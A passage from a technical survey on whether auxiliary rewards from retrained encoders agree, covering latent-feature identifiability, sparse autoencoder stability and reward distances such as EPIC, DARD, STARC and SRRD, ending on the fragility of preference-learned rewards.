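Runs with identical data can diverge too. Lucas and colleagues proved that the linear VAE's objective adds no local maxima to those of the statistical model behind it. But their deep VAEs reached clearly different objective values when the noise variance was initialized differently, which suggests that training can get stuck at different solutions. In SafeLife, the levels also differed between curricula, so the most useful feature for rebuilding the screens could easily differ.

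### Order and rotation when there are several features

Two encoders with more than one latent feature can learn the same features in a different order. The KL term is a sum over features, so it doesn't depend on their order, and the decoder can undo the swap. But the random weights are assigned by each feature's place in the order. If the weights are 0.2 and 0.9, one run may reward mainly the number of living cells, and another mainly the position of the crate.

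Features can also mix. If two latent features are the axes of a plane, rotating the plane by 45° replaces them with two blends, and a decoder that first reverses the rotation loses no information. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) shows that the VAE objective doesn't change under any such rotation if the encoder can rotate its noise too. An ordinary VAE can't do this, because it adds noise to each feature independently.

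They illustrate the consequence with a small decoder. The noise in its two features adds an error of 50σ_1² + 3σ_2² to the output, and the KL term in effect fixes the product of σ_1 and σ_2. If the product is 1, the lowest possible error is 2√(50 × 3) = 24.5, reached when the first feature has much less noise than the second. After a 45° rotation, the coefficients become 30.5 and 22.5, and the lowest possible error rises to 52.4. Training therefore pushes toward features that differ as much as possible in importance.

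This preference disappears when two features matter equally. Lucas and colleagues found that a linear VAE identifies the individual directions only if their variances differ. The preference is also weaker on real images than the theory might suggest. Rolínek and colleagues measured how far decoders were from perfect alignment, which scores 0. On handwritten digits, a VAE scored 1.59, a plain autoencoder 1.83 and a random decoder 2.11. The VAE's score was only about a quarter of the way from the random decoder's score to 0, so its features may still mix differently from run to run.

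### What the slope of a learning curve can show

The slope has the same arbitrary units as the reward, divided by training steps. A positive scale factor can't turn a rising curve into a falling one, so a clear and lasting rise shows that the agent is learning. It doesn't show which of two agents learned more. In this made-up example, the returns are total auxiliary rewards per episode:

| | Run A | Run B |
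|---|---|---|
| Average return of a random policy | 20 | −3 |
| Standard deviation of the random policy's returns | 40 | 2 |
| Average return after a million steps | 60 | 3 |
| Rise | 40 | 6 |
| Rise divided by standard deviation | 1 | 3 |

Run A's curve is almost seven times as steep as run B's. But run A's agent ended up only one standard deviation above a random policy, which such a policy would match fairly often by luck. Run B's agent ended up three above, which a random policy would almost never reach.

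The last row would make a better display than the raw reward:

(average return after training − average return of a random policy) / standard deviation of the random policy's returns

Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change this fraction, because it scales the top and bottom equally. Adding a constant to the reward also has no effect if all episodes have the same length. The standard deviation should come from repeated episodes on each level, averaged over levels, because otherwise it would include differences between levels that no policy can influence.

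This measure removes the difference in units but not the other two. If one encoder rewards living cells and another rewards a crate's position, a score of 3 for the crate and 1 for the cells may just mean that crates are easier to control. The score also doesn't show how much better the best possible policy would do.

Plots of raw reward are particularly misleading when the number of features, Z, changes. Suppose the active features are uncorrelated, each has a standard deviation of about 1, and their weights are drawn between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of the combined reward is about √(Z/3), which is 1.2 for Z = 4, 2.3 for Z = 16 and 4.6 for Z = 64. The curve for Z = 64 could therefore be four times as steep as the curve for Z = 4 with no difference in learning. Collapsed features would make the curve flatter.

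Turner and colleagues nevertheless conclude from these curves that rewards with more features are harder to learn. They may be right, but the steepness of the curves can't establish it. The shaded bands, which show one standard deviation, don't help either. If they cover several runs, they combine differences in learning with differences in units. Turner and colleagues could separate the two by dividing each run's rewards as above before averaging the runs, which would take a few random episodes per run.

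### What theory guarantees about retrained encoders

A model is identifiable if enough data determine its latent features, at least up to some simple change such as a reversal. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved an early negative result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*: for two or more independent latent features, infinitely many transformations mix all the features while leaving their joint distribution unchanged. For example, take two normally distributed features and rotate each point of the plane around the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre. Every ring around the centre keeps its points and its density, but each new feature is a nonlinear function of both old ones. The decoder can undo the change, so the images alone don't reveal which set of features is right.

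With one latent feature, the only smooth one-to-one transformations that preserve a normal distribution are leaving the feature unchanged and reflecting it about its mean. This would seem to favour Turner and colleagues' default of Z = 1 if the model reproduced the data perfectly and both runs had the same data. Neither condition holds, because one number can't describe a whole SafeLife board and each run explores separately.

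*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) shows how to recover more by letting the distribution of the latent features depend on something else that the designer observes, such as a class label or the time. Under further conditions, two runs then learn the same features except for their order and a separate transformation of each one. These transformations matter for a reward because they can reverse a feature or stretch it unevenly, although Khemakhem and colleagues remark that they may not matter in many applications. In SafeLife, the level number could serve as the extra observation, but nobody seems to have tried it.

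Later results need no extra observation, but they replace it with other assumptions:

- *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) contains a proof that the features are identifiable up to an affine transformation if their distribution is a mixture of normal distributions and the decoder is an invertible ReLU network, which is linear in pieces. For a single feature, only the scale, the zero point and the sign would then differ between runs. Turner and colleagues' encoder assumes a single normal distribution, and its layers are smooth curves instead of linear pieces.
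- *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) covers data made up of zeros and ones, where each probability depends on a weighted sum of the features. As the number of observed variables grows, the decoder becomes identifiable up to a rotation, even if training also learns the distribution of the features. SafeLife's grey pixels and deep decoder fall outside this case.
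- Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, make weaker assumptions and get an approximate result. If two runs produce the same outputs, their features agree up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). Here the decoder locally changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The bound is twelve times as large for L = 1 as for L = 0.01.

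Nelson and colleagues also distinguish whether retraining gives the same features again from whether those features match the real causes of the data. Only the first matters for comparing auxiliary rewards. Features can fail to match the real causes even in simple models. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, shows that in classical factor analysis the underlying causes stay uncertain even after one has settled the rotation, and that this uncertainty vanishes only as the number of observed variables grows without limit.

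Nelson and colleagues use independent component analysis (ICA) to remove the remaining rotation. ICA looks for the directions in which the features are statistically independent, which leaves only the order and signs of the features undetermined. Nelson and colleagues consider these unresolvable in general, because there is no reason for a horizontal position to increase towards the right rather than the left. ICA relies on the features not being normally distributed. A VAE's KL term pushes them towards a normal distribution, so ICA may work less well on Turner and colleagues' encoder than on the plain autoencoders in the study.

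### How much do retrained networks agree in practice?

Nelson and colleagues measured the agreement between pairs of networks with the same design and training data. For two copies of the image classifier ResNet-18, the average error was 38% of the width of the feature space after they matched individual features, and 21% after the best rotation. For two copies of a small language model, Pythia 160M, the figures were 22% and 15%. Differences in orientation therefore explained much of the apparent disagreement, but a considerable part remained after rotation.

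Locatello and colleagues had earlier trained more than 12,000 VAEs on seven data sets with known causes, using 50 random seeds for every setting, and scored how cleanly each model separated those causes. The choice of training objective explained 37% of the variation in scores, and the objective together with its main setting explained 59%. The researchers attribute the rest to the seed. These scores don't directly measure whether two runs agree, but they show that a designer can't count on a second run to separate the same features as the first. Reconstruction error and other measures that need no labels also didn't reliably identify which runs had gone well.

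Sparse autoencoders provide more direct evidence, because researchers have matched their features one by one across runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They matched the features one-to-one to maximize overall similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. 42% of the features recurred for Pythia 160M, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoder had 131,000 features. Many of the features that did not recur still had a clear meaning, so one run misses features that another would find.

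Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller autoencoders, after longer training, and with an older method that penalises active features instead of fixing how many are active.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and looked for each feature in the other 95 runs. About 52% of the features appeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% appeared in at most 5%. Their matching rule was more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's, so the two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable. Removing unstable features, which fail to recur across runs, damaged the reconstruction far less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features.

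However, the unstable features together spanned nearly the same space in each run, and that space had fewer dimensions than the one spanned by the stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in which 80 of the true features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time because each run divided the plane differently. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real language model.

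### Random combinations of features that recur only as a group

The sparse autoencoders trained on language models had thousands of features, and both studies used the same training data across seeds. Turner and colleagues' runs also differed in their exploration data, so their encoders could have agreed less. But one feature that accounts for a large part of the screen may be more stable than thousands of small ones. Training several encoders, at only about half a GPU-hour each, and comparing their outputs on the same screens would show how well they agree in SafeLife.

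If SafeLife encoders behave like the sparse autoencoders, the set of rewards you can build from the latent features will be more reproducible than any single reward. Suppose a second encoder learns the same two features as the first, but in the opposite order and with one sign reversed, so that its outputs are E′_1 = −E_2 and E′_2 = E_1. The reward 0.2E_1 + 0.9E_2 is then −0.9E′_1 + 0.2E′_2 in the second run. More generally, if the second encoder's outputs are a rotation of the first one's, applying the same rotation to the weights recovers the old reward exactly. A designer can estimate the new weights by running both encoders on the same screens and fitting the old reward to the new features. A poor fit shows that the second encoder lacks something the old reward depended on.

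Drawing new weights in each run doesn't do this, because all the weights are positive. The recovered reward in the example has a weight of −0.9, so it could never come up in the second run. Positive weights also make rewards from one encoder more alike than they look. For uncorrelated features with equal spread, two such rewards have a correlation of about 0.75 when Z is large. If two runs learn the same features with independent random signs, the average correlation between their rewards is zero. An experiment that draws several rewards from one encoder therefore gets much less varied rewards than one that retrains the encoder each time.

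Random weights also don't depend on how important a feature is to the image. In the linear VAE, a feature with λ = 10v has a standard deviation of 0.95, and one with λ = 2v has a standard deviation of 0.71, even though it accounts for only a fifth as much of the variation in the images. Both get a weight from the same range, so a minor feature adds almost as much to the reward as a major one. If minor features are less stable in VAEs too, rewards with a large Z will vary more from run to run. Multiplying each feature by the size of its effect on the decoder's output before drawing the weights would reduce the influence of minor features, but it would also make the reward less sensitive to small objects such as the vase.

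## How can two reward functions with different units be compared?

Two reward functions express the same goal if they rank all policies in the same order. A useful distance between rewards is unaffected by any change that preserves this ranking, such as a change of units, and grows as the rankings become more different. Researchers have proposed several such distances since 2020. The best known reduces to a correlation over a shared set of screens when applied to the outputs of two encoders.

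### When two rewards express the same goal

Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every policy's total by that number, so the ranking stays the same.

Potential shaping also preserves the ranking, though this is less obvious. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called the potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a long episode, these additions cancel from one step to the next. If Φ is bounded, only −Φ(s_0) remains, where s_0 is the starting state, so every policy's total changes by the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that any other kind of addition changes the best policies for some reward in some environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates their theorem and adds that shaping lowers the optimal Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s).

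Suppose the robot in the flat can move between the hall and the dock in one step. With γ = 0.9 and potentials of 0 for the hall and 10 for the dock, shaping changes its reward as follows:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to dock | 1 | 10 |
| Dock to dock | 1 | 0 |
| Dock to hall | 0 | −10 |

The original reward function gives the robot 1 for every step that ends at the dock. The shaped one gives 10 for arriving, −10 for leaving and 0 for staying. Despite these different values, the robot does best under both by going to the dock and staying there.

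If the task never ends, adding a constant k to every reward is a special case of shaping, with Φ = −k/(1 − γ) in every state.

If the environment's dynamics are fixed, a designer can also redistribute reward over the possible next states. Suppose pushing through the passage breaks the vase half the time. A reward of 1 for the push is then equivalent to a reward of 2 if the vase survives and 0 if it breaks, because the expected reward is 1 either way. If someone pads the vase so that it breaks only one time in ten, the expected reward of the second scheme rises to 1.8 and the two are no longer equivalent.

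Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in a fixed environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution turns one into the other.

Having the same best policy is a weaker condition. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

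### EPIC removes the shaping and then correlates

Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Its first step converts each reward to a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently at random, and A is a random action. The term R(s, A, S′) gives the average reward for leaving s. Shaping lowers both this average and the reward for the actual move by Φ(s), so subtracting the average from the reward cancels Φ(s). The term γR(s′, A, S′) cancels γΦ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes the remaining constant.

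In the flat, with both places equally likely, the average shaped reward is 5 for moves that start in the hall, −5 for moves that start in the dock and 0 overall. The canonical reward for moving from the hall to the dock is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5. The original reward's canonical form also gives 0.5 for this move, and the two canonical forms agree on the other three moves.

The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a set of transitions and converts it to a distance:

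D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The set of transitions, with their frequencies, is the coverage distribution. Suppose it consists of four equally common transitions, on which one reward's canonical values are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Other rewards then have these distances from it:

| Values of the other reward | ρ | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 15, 25, 35 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 4, 9 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | −1 | 1 |

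Two uncorrelated rewards are 0.71 apart. The square root makes the distance sensitive to small disagreements, so even a correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

### For encoder rewards, EPIC is an ordinary correlation

Turner and colleagues' auxiliary reward depends only on the current state, which simplifies the canonical form. The average reward for leaving s′ is R(s′), the average for leaving s is R(s), and the overall average is a constant, R̄. This gives

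C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s) + γR(s′) − R(s) − γR̄ = γ(R(s′) − R̄).

The factor γ and the constant R̄ do not affect correlation, so the EPIC distance between two encoder rewards depends only on the correlation between the encoders' outputs on the same screens. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) applies EPIC to similar rewards that depend only on visual observations.

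Two training runs could be compared as follows:

1. Collect screens from random play and from the trained agents of both runs.
2. Compute both rewards on every screen, using the encoders' means without the noise.
3. Subtract each level's average from both sets of rewards.
4. Compute ρ and D.
5. If ρ is close to 1, fit a straight line to convert one run's units into the other's.

In the earlier example, two encoders both rewarded living cells, but for a screen with 100 cells, one gave a reward of 4 and the other gave 0.5. Their outputs on shared screens have a correlation of 1, and the line R_A = 2R_B + 3 converts 0.5 into 4.

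Subtracting the level averages is not part of the standard EPIC method, but it matters when an agent can't move between levels, because only reward differences within a level are then relevant to the agent. Suppose 90% of the variance in both rewards comes from the same differences between levels, and the remaining 10% is unrelated. The raw correlation is 0.9 and the distance is 0.22, so the rewards appear to agree closely. After the averages are subtracted, the correlation is 0 and the distance is 0.71.

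A level that ends at the exit needs another adjustment, because correlation ignores a constant added to every reward, and that constant can affect whether the agent should leave early. A designer can add the finished level to the comparison as one more screen, with a reward of 0 in both runs. The designer then can't subtract the level averages, because that would remove the constant again. Suppose the rewards on three screens are −1, 0 and 1 in one run and 1, 2 and 3 in the other. The distance between the two reward functions is 0 without the finished level and 0.43 with it.

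A small distance doesn't guarantee the same best policy. In another earlier example, two encoders ordered boards by their number of living cells but spaced them differently. For boards with 60, 70, 80 and 90 living cells, one gave rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the other gave 0, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. The distance between these reward functions is only 0.18, yet a still pattern was the best choice under one and an oscillating pattern was the best under the other. Correlating ranks instead of values would hide the difference, because the order is the same.

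### A maze, and a reward built to defeat the method

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in PointMaze, a simulation in which an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They measured how far several rewards were from the true one, using transitions from random play, an expert, and a mixture of the two. They also trained agents on each reward and recorded how much true reward those agents earned.

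| Reward | Distance, random play | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

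Agents trained on the true reward earned −5.2. EPIC ranked the four learned rewards in the same order with all three sets of transitions, and each distance varied by less than a factor of two. The distances also predicted how well agents would do in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to make the method fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random play rarely reaches that spot, and the expert has no reason to go there. On random play, Mirage therefore looked closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards did, although agents trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. The mixture of expert and random moves revealed the problem, because the expert's moves took the agent around the wall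 and random moves then took it off the expert's path.

Two encoders may also agree on screens from random play but disagree on screens from a skilled agent's play, so the first step of the procedure includes screens from trained agents.

A simpler idea is to correlate total rewards per episode, since learning curves show these totals. Gleave and colleagues tried this in PointMass, where an agent moves along a line, and got a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards. The distance should be zero, but shaping changes each total by −Φ(s_0), which varied because the episodes started in different states. Searching for the closest equivalent reward instead gave 0.58 because the search was inaccurate, and the full comparison took 31 hours. EPIC correctly gave almost zero and took less than two hours.

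### How much reward a given distance can cost

Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on regret, the reward an agent loses by following the wrong reward function. If π_A and π_B are the best policies for rewards R_A and R_B, and G_A is a policy's total under R_A, then

G_A(π_A) − G_A(π_B) ≤ 16 K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ).

‖R_A‖ is the root-mean-square size of R_A. K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the two policies. If either policy makes some transition ten times as often as that transition appears in the distribution, K is at least 10.

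This limit is too loose to be very useful in practice. Suppose an encoder's output has a root-mean-square size of 1 and stays between −2 and 2. The returns of any two policies then differ by at most 4/(1 − γ). The limit is tighter than this only if D is below 1/(4K), which for K = 10 means a distance below 0.025 or, equivalently, a correlation above 0.99875. The experiments are better evidence that EPIC predicts performance.

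There is no matching lower limit, because in an environment where every action leads to the same random next state, all policies earn the same return no matter how far apart the reward functions are.

### DARD avoids impossible moves

EPIC's canonical form averages over moves between arbitrary pairs of states, including moves that can't happen. This makes the distance valid for any dynamics, but a learned reward may give meaningless values for impossible moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. The reward network was never trained on anything similar, so its output is arbitrary.

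Their distance, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), replaces the arbitrary next states with ones that a model of the environment predicts:

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The last term may still involve a move from S′ to S″ that can't happen in one step, but the two states are close together.

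Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, an agent avoids moving balls on its way to a goal, and in Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target. The table shows distances from the true reward, measured on random play, and the true reward that agents earned after training.

| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: earned | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: earned |
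|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right for possible moves, noise for others | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, the EPIC distance from the true reward was about as large for a usable reward as for an unrelated one. In Reacher, the reward learned from preferences was the closer of the two learned rewards under EPIC, although agents trained on it earned less than half as much as agents trained on the other. DARD ordered the rewards correctly in both environments, but its distances in Reacher (0.050 and 0.064) barely reflect how much worse one reward was. The Bouncing Balls experiment also favours DARD by design, because Wulfe and colleagues gave the reward network input features that make errors on impossible moves likely.

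An encoder doesn't have this problem, because it takes one screen at a time and never has to evaluate a move. For its reward, DARD's canonical form becomes

γ(R(s′) − E[R(S′)]),

which compares the next screen with the average of the screens that could have followed s. Differences between levels cancel without any adjustment. But one action changes a SafeLife screen only slightly, so the bracket will usually be small and errors in the estimate could swamp it. Wulfe and colleagues found the same weakness in PointMaze, where neighbouring transitions had almost identical rewards, and they advise against using DARD in such environments.

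### STARC compares what actions are worth

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, describe a family of distances for environments with fixed dynamics. Each one is built in three steps:

1. Convert both rewards to a canonical form that removes shaping and redistribution over next states.
2. Divide each result by its size, which removes the units.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

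The easiest canonical form to compute uses any fixed policy π, for example random play:

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

V(s) is the total discounted reward that π would collect from s. The expectation is the Q-value of action a under π, so the canonical reward measures how much better or worse the action is than what π would do on average. If π always does nothing, the canonical reward becomes Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op), the difference inside the AUP penalty. The only difference is that AUP calculates Q-values for an agent that pursues the auxiliary reward after its first action, whereas here the agent does nothing after it.

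Suppose a random encoder's output rises by 6 when the sun shines on the floor of the flat and by 1.8 when the vase is whole, and each is true in half the images, independently of the other. The output's correlation with a reward for a whole vase is 0.29, so the EPIC distance between them is 0.60, not much less than for unrelated rewards. But the robot can't affect the sun, so with exact values the sunlight cancels out of STARC's canonical form, as it does out of the AUP penalty, and the STARC distance is 0.

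Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance d limits regret from both sides. For any two policies where R_2 rates π_2 at least as highly as π_1,

J_1(π_1) − J_1(π_2) ≤ U · (max J_1 − min J_1) · d(R_1, R_2),

where J_1 is a policy's total under R_1 and U is a constant for the environment. So if d is small, an agent that improves its policy according to R_2 can lose only a small share of the reward available under R_1. Conversely, for any two rewards there is some pair of policies for which this share is at least L · d, where L is another positive constant. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any two distances with this property differ by at most constant factors, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially.

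One objection to EPIC is that its regret bound depends on the size of the reward function rather than on the range of total rewards an agent can achieve. This matters for encoders whose output varies mainly between levels. Suppose the output has a root-mean-square size of 1, but the agent can change it by only 0.1 within a level. With γ = 0.97, the total rewards of the best and worst policies differ by at most 0.1/0.03 = 3.3. Even with K = 1 and a distance of 0.01, EPIC's bound allows a loss of 5.3, so it doesn't rule out the worst policy.

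Two reward functions can rank all policies identically in every environment and still have a positive EPIC distance. DARD has no proven regret bound, and the rewards for impossible transitions can still affect it.

Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. Measuring size and distance by absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. With a poor choice of measures, the correlation for EPIC's canonical form fell to 0.052.

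These environments were small enough for exact calculation. In Reacher, where Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples, the results were much less precise:

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| The same, with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| Also rewards a second, less important target | 1.26 | Small |
| Random | 1.38 | About 1.41 |
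| The negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

On this scale, the maximum distance is 2 and unrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart. The order is right, but the estimated distance to an equivalent reward was 0.90 instead of 0. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to noise, which can only increase a sum of absolute differences. A designer could therefore learn very little from an estimate of 0.9 for two encoders by itself. One could estimate the distance from a reward to itself, using two separately trained value networks, and treat the result as the zero point.

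### When only a few transitions have known rewards

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) addresses cases where the reward function is unavailable and there is only a log of transitions with their rewards. In a 10 by 10 grid, EPIC's canonical form needs rewards for at least 10,000 moves between pairs of squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves.

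The effect appears in an example with eight states, where every reward is 1 plus random shaping. EPIC should give each of these rewards the same canonical value, and it did when all transitions were available. The standard deviation of one transition's canonical value was 2.84 when a third of the transitions were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

Their alternative, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), averages mainly over transitions that follow one another in the log. This leaves some shaping behind, so the formula has four additional terms to cancel it. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that the remaining error has a limit one third as large as EPIC's and half as large as DARD's. However, they measure this error relative to the number of terms in the formula. SRRD has eight terms and the others have four, so part of the advantage may come from how the error is defined.

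In experiments, SRRD needed fewer transitions than EPIC or DARD to identify equivalent rewards. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, EPIC performed barely better than a plain correlation with no correction for shaping.

They also used the distances to identify which of several agents a reward function came from, by finding the most similar reward functions whose agents were known. SRRD was the most accurate in 23 of 28 combinations of environment and reward type. On average, it beat EPIC by about 4 percentage points and plain correlation by about 6. These gains are modest, given that plain correlation requires almost no work.

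Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of their experiments because it requires learning a value function, which they consider contrary to the purpose of comparing rewards directly. This objection is weaker for AUP, where the agent already learns Q-values for its auxiliary reward over a million steps. SRRD adds little if the encoders were saved, because a saved encoder can compute its reward for any screen.

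### Matching an unsupervised reward to a task

*Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel, 2022) uses EPIC to choose between learned reward functions. In the first stage of the method, a robot learns a range of skills without being given a task. Each skill has a code z, and a network learns to score how well a transition fits each code. That score is the reward for practising the skill, so this stage produces a reward function and a trained policy for each skill.

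When a task arrives with its own reward, the method looks for the skill whose reward is closest to it:

z* = argmin_z D_EPIC(R_skill(·, z), R_task)

The search uses only states sampled from the robot's workspace, so it needs no trials in the environment. The robot then uses the policy for z*, with or without further training.

When a robot arm had to reach a target, skills chosen this way scored 95.9 before any further training, compared with 16.7 for a random skill. When it had to push a block, they scored 80.2, compared with 51.5. Methods that tried out skills in the environment scored between 85.0 and 97.3 on the first task and between 72.1 and 75.4 on the second. The results varied more on longer tasks, and all are averages over only three seeds.

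One experiment replaced EPIC with simpler measures of the difference between rewards. Choosing skills by EPIC gave a score of 21.0, compared with 8.7 for the absolute difference and 7.9 for the squared difference. Adding a learned scale factor to the simpler measures lowered their scores to 5.5 and 4.0, so EPIC's advantage probably didn't come only from handling different units.

Adeniji and colleagues had a task reward to match. With AUP, a designer could instead use the first run's auxiliary reward as the target and choose weights on the second encoder's features to match it as closely as possible. Because the second reward is a weighted sum of those features, least squares can find the weights without a search, giving the highest possible correlation with the target and therefore the smallest EPIC distance.

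### Which distance suits which purpose

The newest distance designed for this purpose appears to be SRRD. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, covers the other three. They differ most clearly in what they compare when the reward depends only on the state:

| Distance | Quantity it compares between two encoders | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Output on the next screen | A quick check of two encoders, or rewards for an environment that may change |
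| DARD | Output on the next screen, minus the average over screens that could have come next | Learned rewards for moves, in a fixed environment |
| SRRD | The same difference as DARD, plus the average output one step later | Logs of rewards whose reward function is lost |
| STARC | Total future output after an action, minus the total expected without choosing it | Predicting differences in behaviour in a fixed environment |

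The correlation is the natural first comparison for two AUP encoders, because it needs only a set of screens and has almost no estimation error. But differences between levels that affect both rewards can make unrelated rewards look similar, and background changes such as sunlight can make equivalent rewards look different. STARC handles both cases correctly in principle, but its accuracy on image-based environments is unknown, and the Reacher result is discouraging.

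The survey recommends such distances mainly for data sets that include the true reward. AUP has no true auxiliary reward, so a small distance shows only that two runs agree. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models by distance and trusting the larger groups, because several methods arrived at the same result. This works when all the models are meant to represent the same thing, such as a user's preferences. Auxiliary rewards learned from ten encoders that all track the sunlight would form a tight group, but an agent using any of them could break the vase without a penalty.

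## What happens when rewards learned from human data are reused or compared across runs?

A reward learned from human data can work well for the agent that trained alongside it but fail for a new agent trained on it. Two rewards learned from the same data can also differ in scale and in how they rank the same options. Researchers have tested for both problems far more in these rewards than in encoder rewards, partly because they can check these rewards against what people want or, in a simulation, against a known true reward.

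### What preferences leave undetermined

Most preference learning uses the Bradley–Terry model. Someone sees two options, A and B, and picks one. If the options have rewards r_A and r_B, the model puts the probability of picking A at

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Training adjusts the reward network to make the recorded choices likely, which means minimising the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

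loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

The probability of picking A over B depends only on the difference between their rewards. If A has a reward of 3 and B has 2, the probability is 73%, and it is still 73% if the rewards are 103 and 102. The data therefore can't determine a constant added to both rewards. With a language model, people compare answers to the same prompt, so every prompt has its own undetermined constant, and an answer that scores 5 on one prompt may be worse than an answer that scores 2 on another.

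The scale of the rewards depends on the length of training as well as on people's preferences, even though the formula always converts a gap of 1 into a 73% probability that the higher-reward option is preferred. Once a network ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its rewards still lowers the loss (from 0.31 to 0.13 for a pair with a gap of 1), so the scale keeps growing until training stops.

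### New agents trained on an old reward

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a learned reward can train a second agent. In each round, the first agent acted, a labeller compared short segments of its behaviour, the reward network learned from the comparisons, and the agent trained on the updated reward. After many rounds, they froze the reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The labeller was a program that sampled its choices from the Bradley–Terry model using a known true reward, so they could score both agents exactly with that reward.

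One environment was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that earns reward for speed, minus a penalty for effort. Each setting produced ten learned rewards, and five new agents were trained on each reward. All settings used 2,000 comparisons, but the first agent trained for up to 8 million steps, depending on the setting. When the first agent trained longer, it performed better, but the new agents performed worse.

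The likely reason is the data. With 8 million steps, the first agent was already running well in most of the segments the labeller compared. With 1 million, the segments covered good and bad running more evenly. A new agent starts out running badly, so a reward learned mostly from good running may give it poor guidance. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis.

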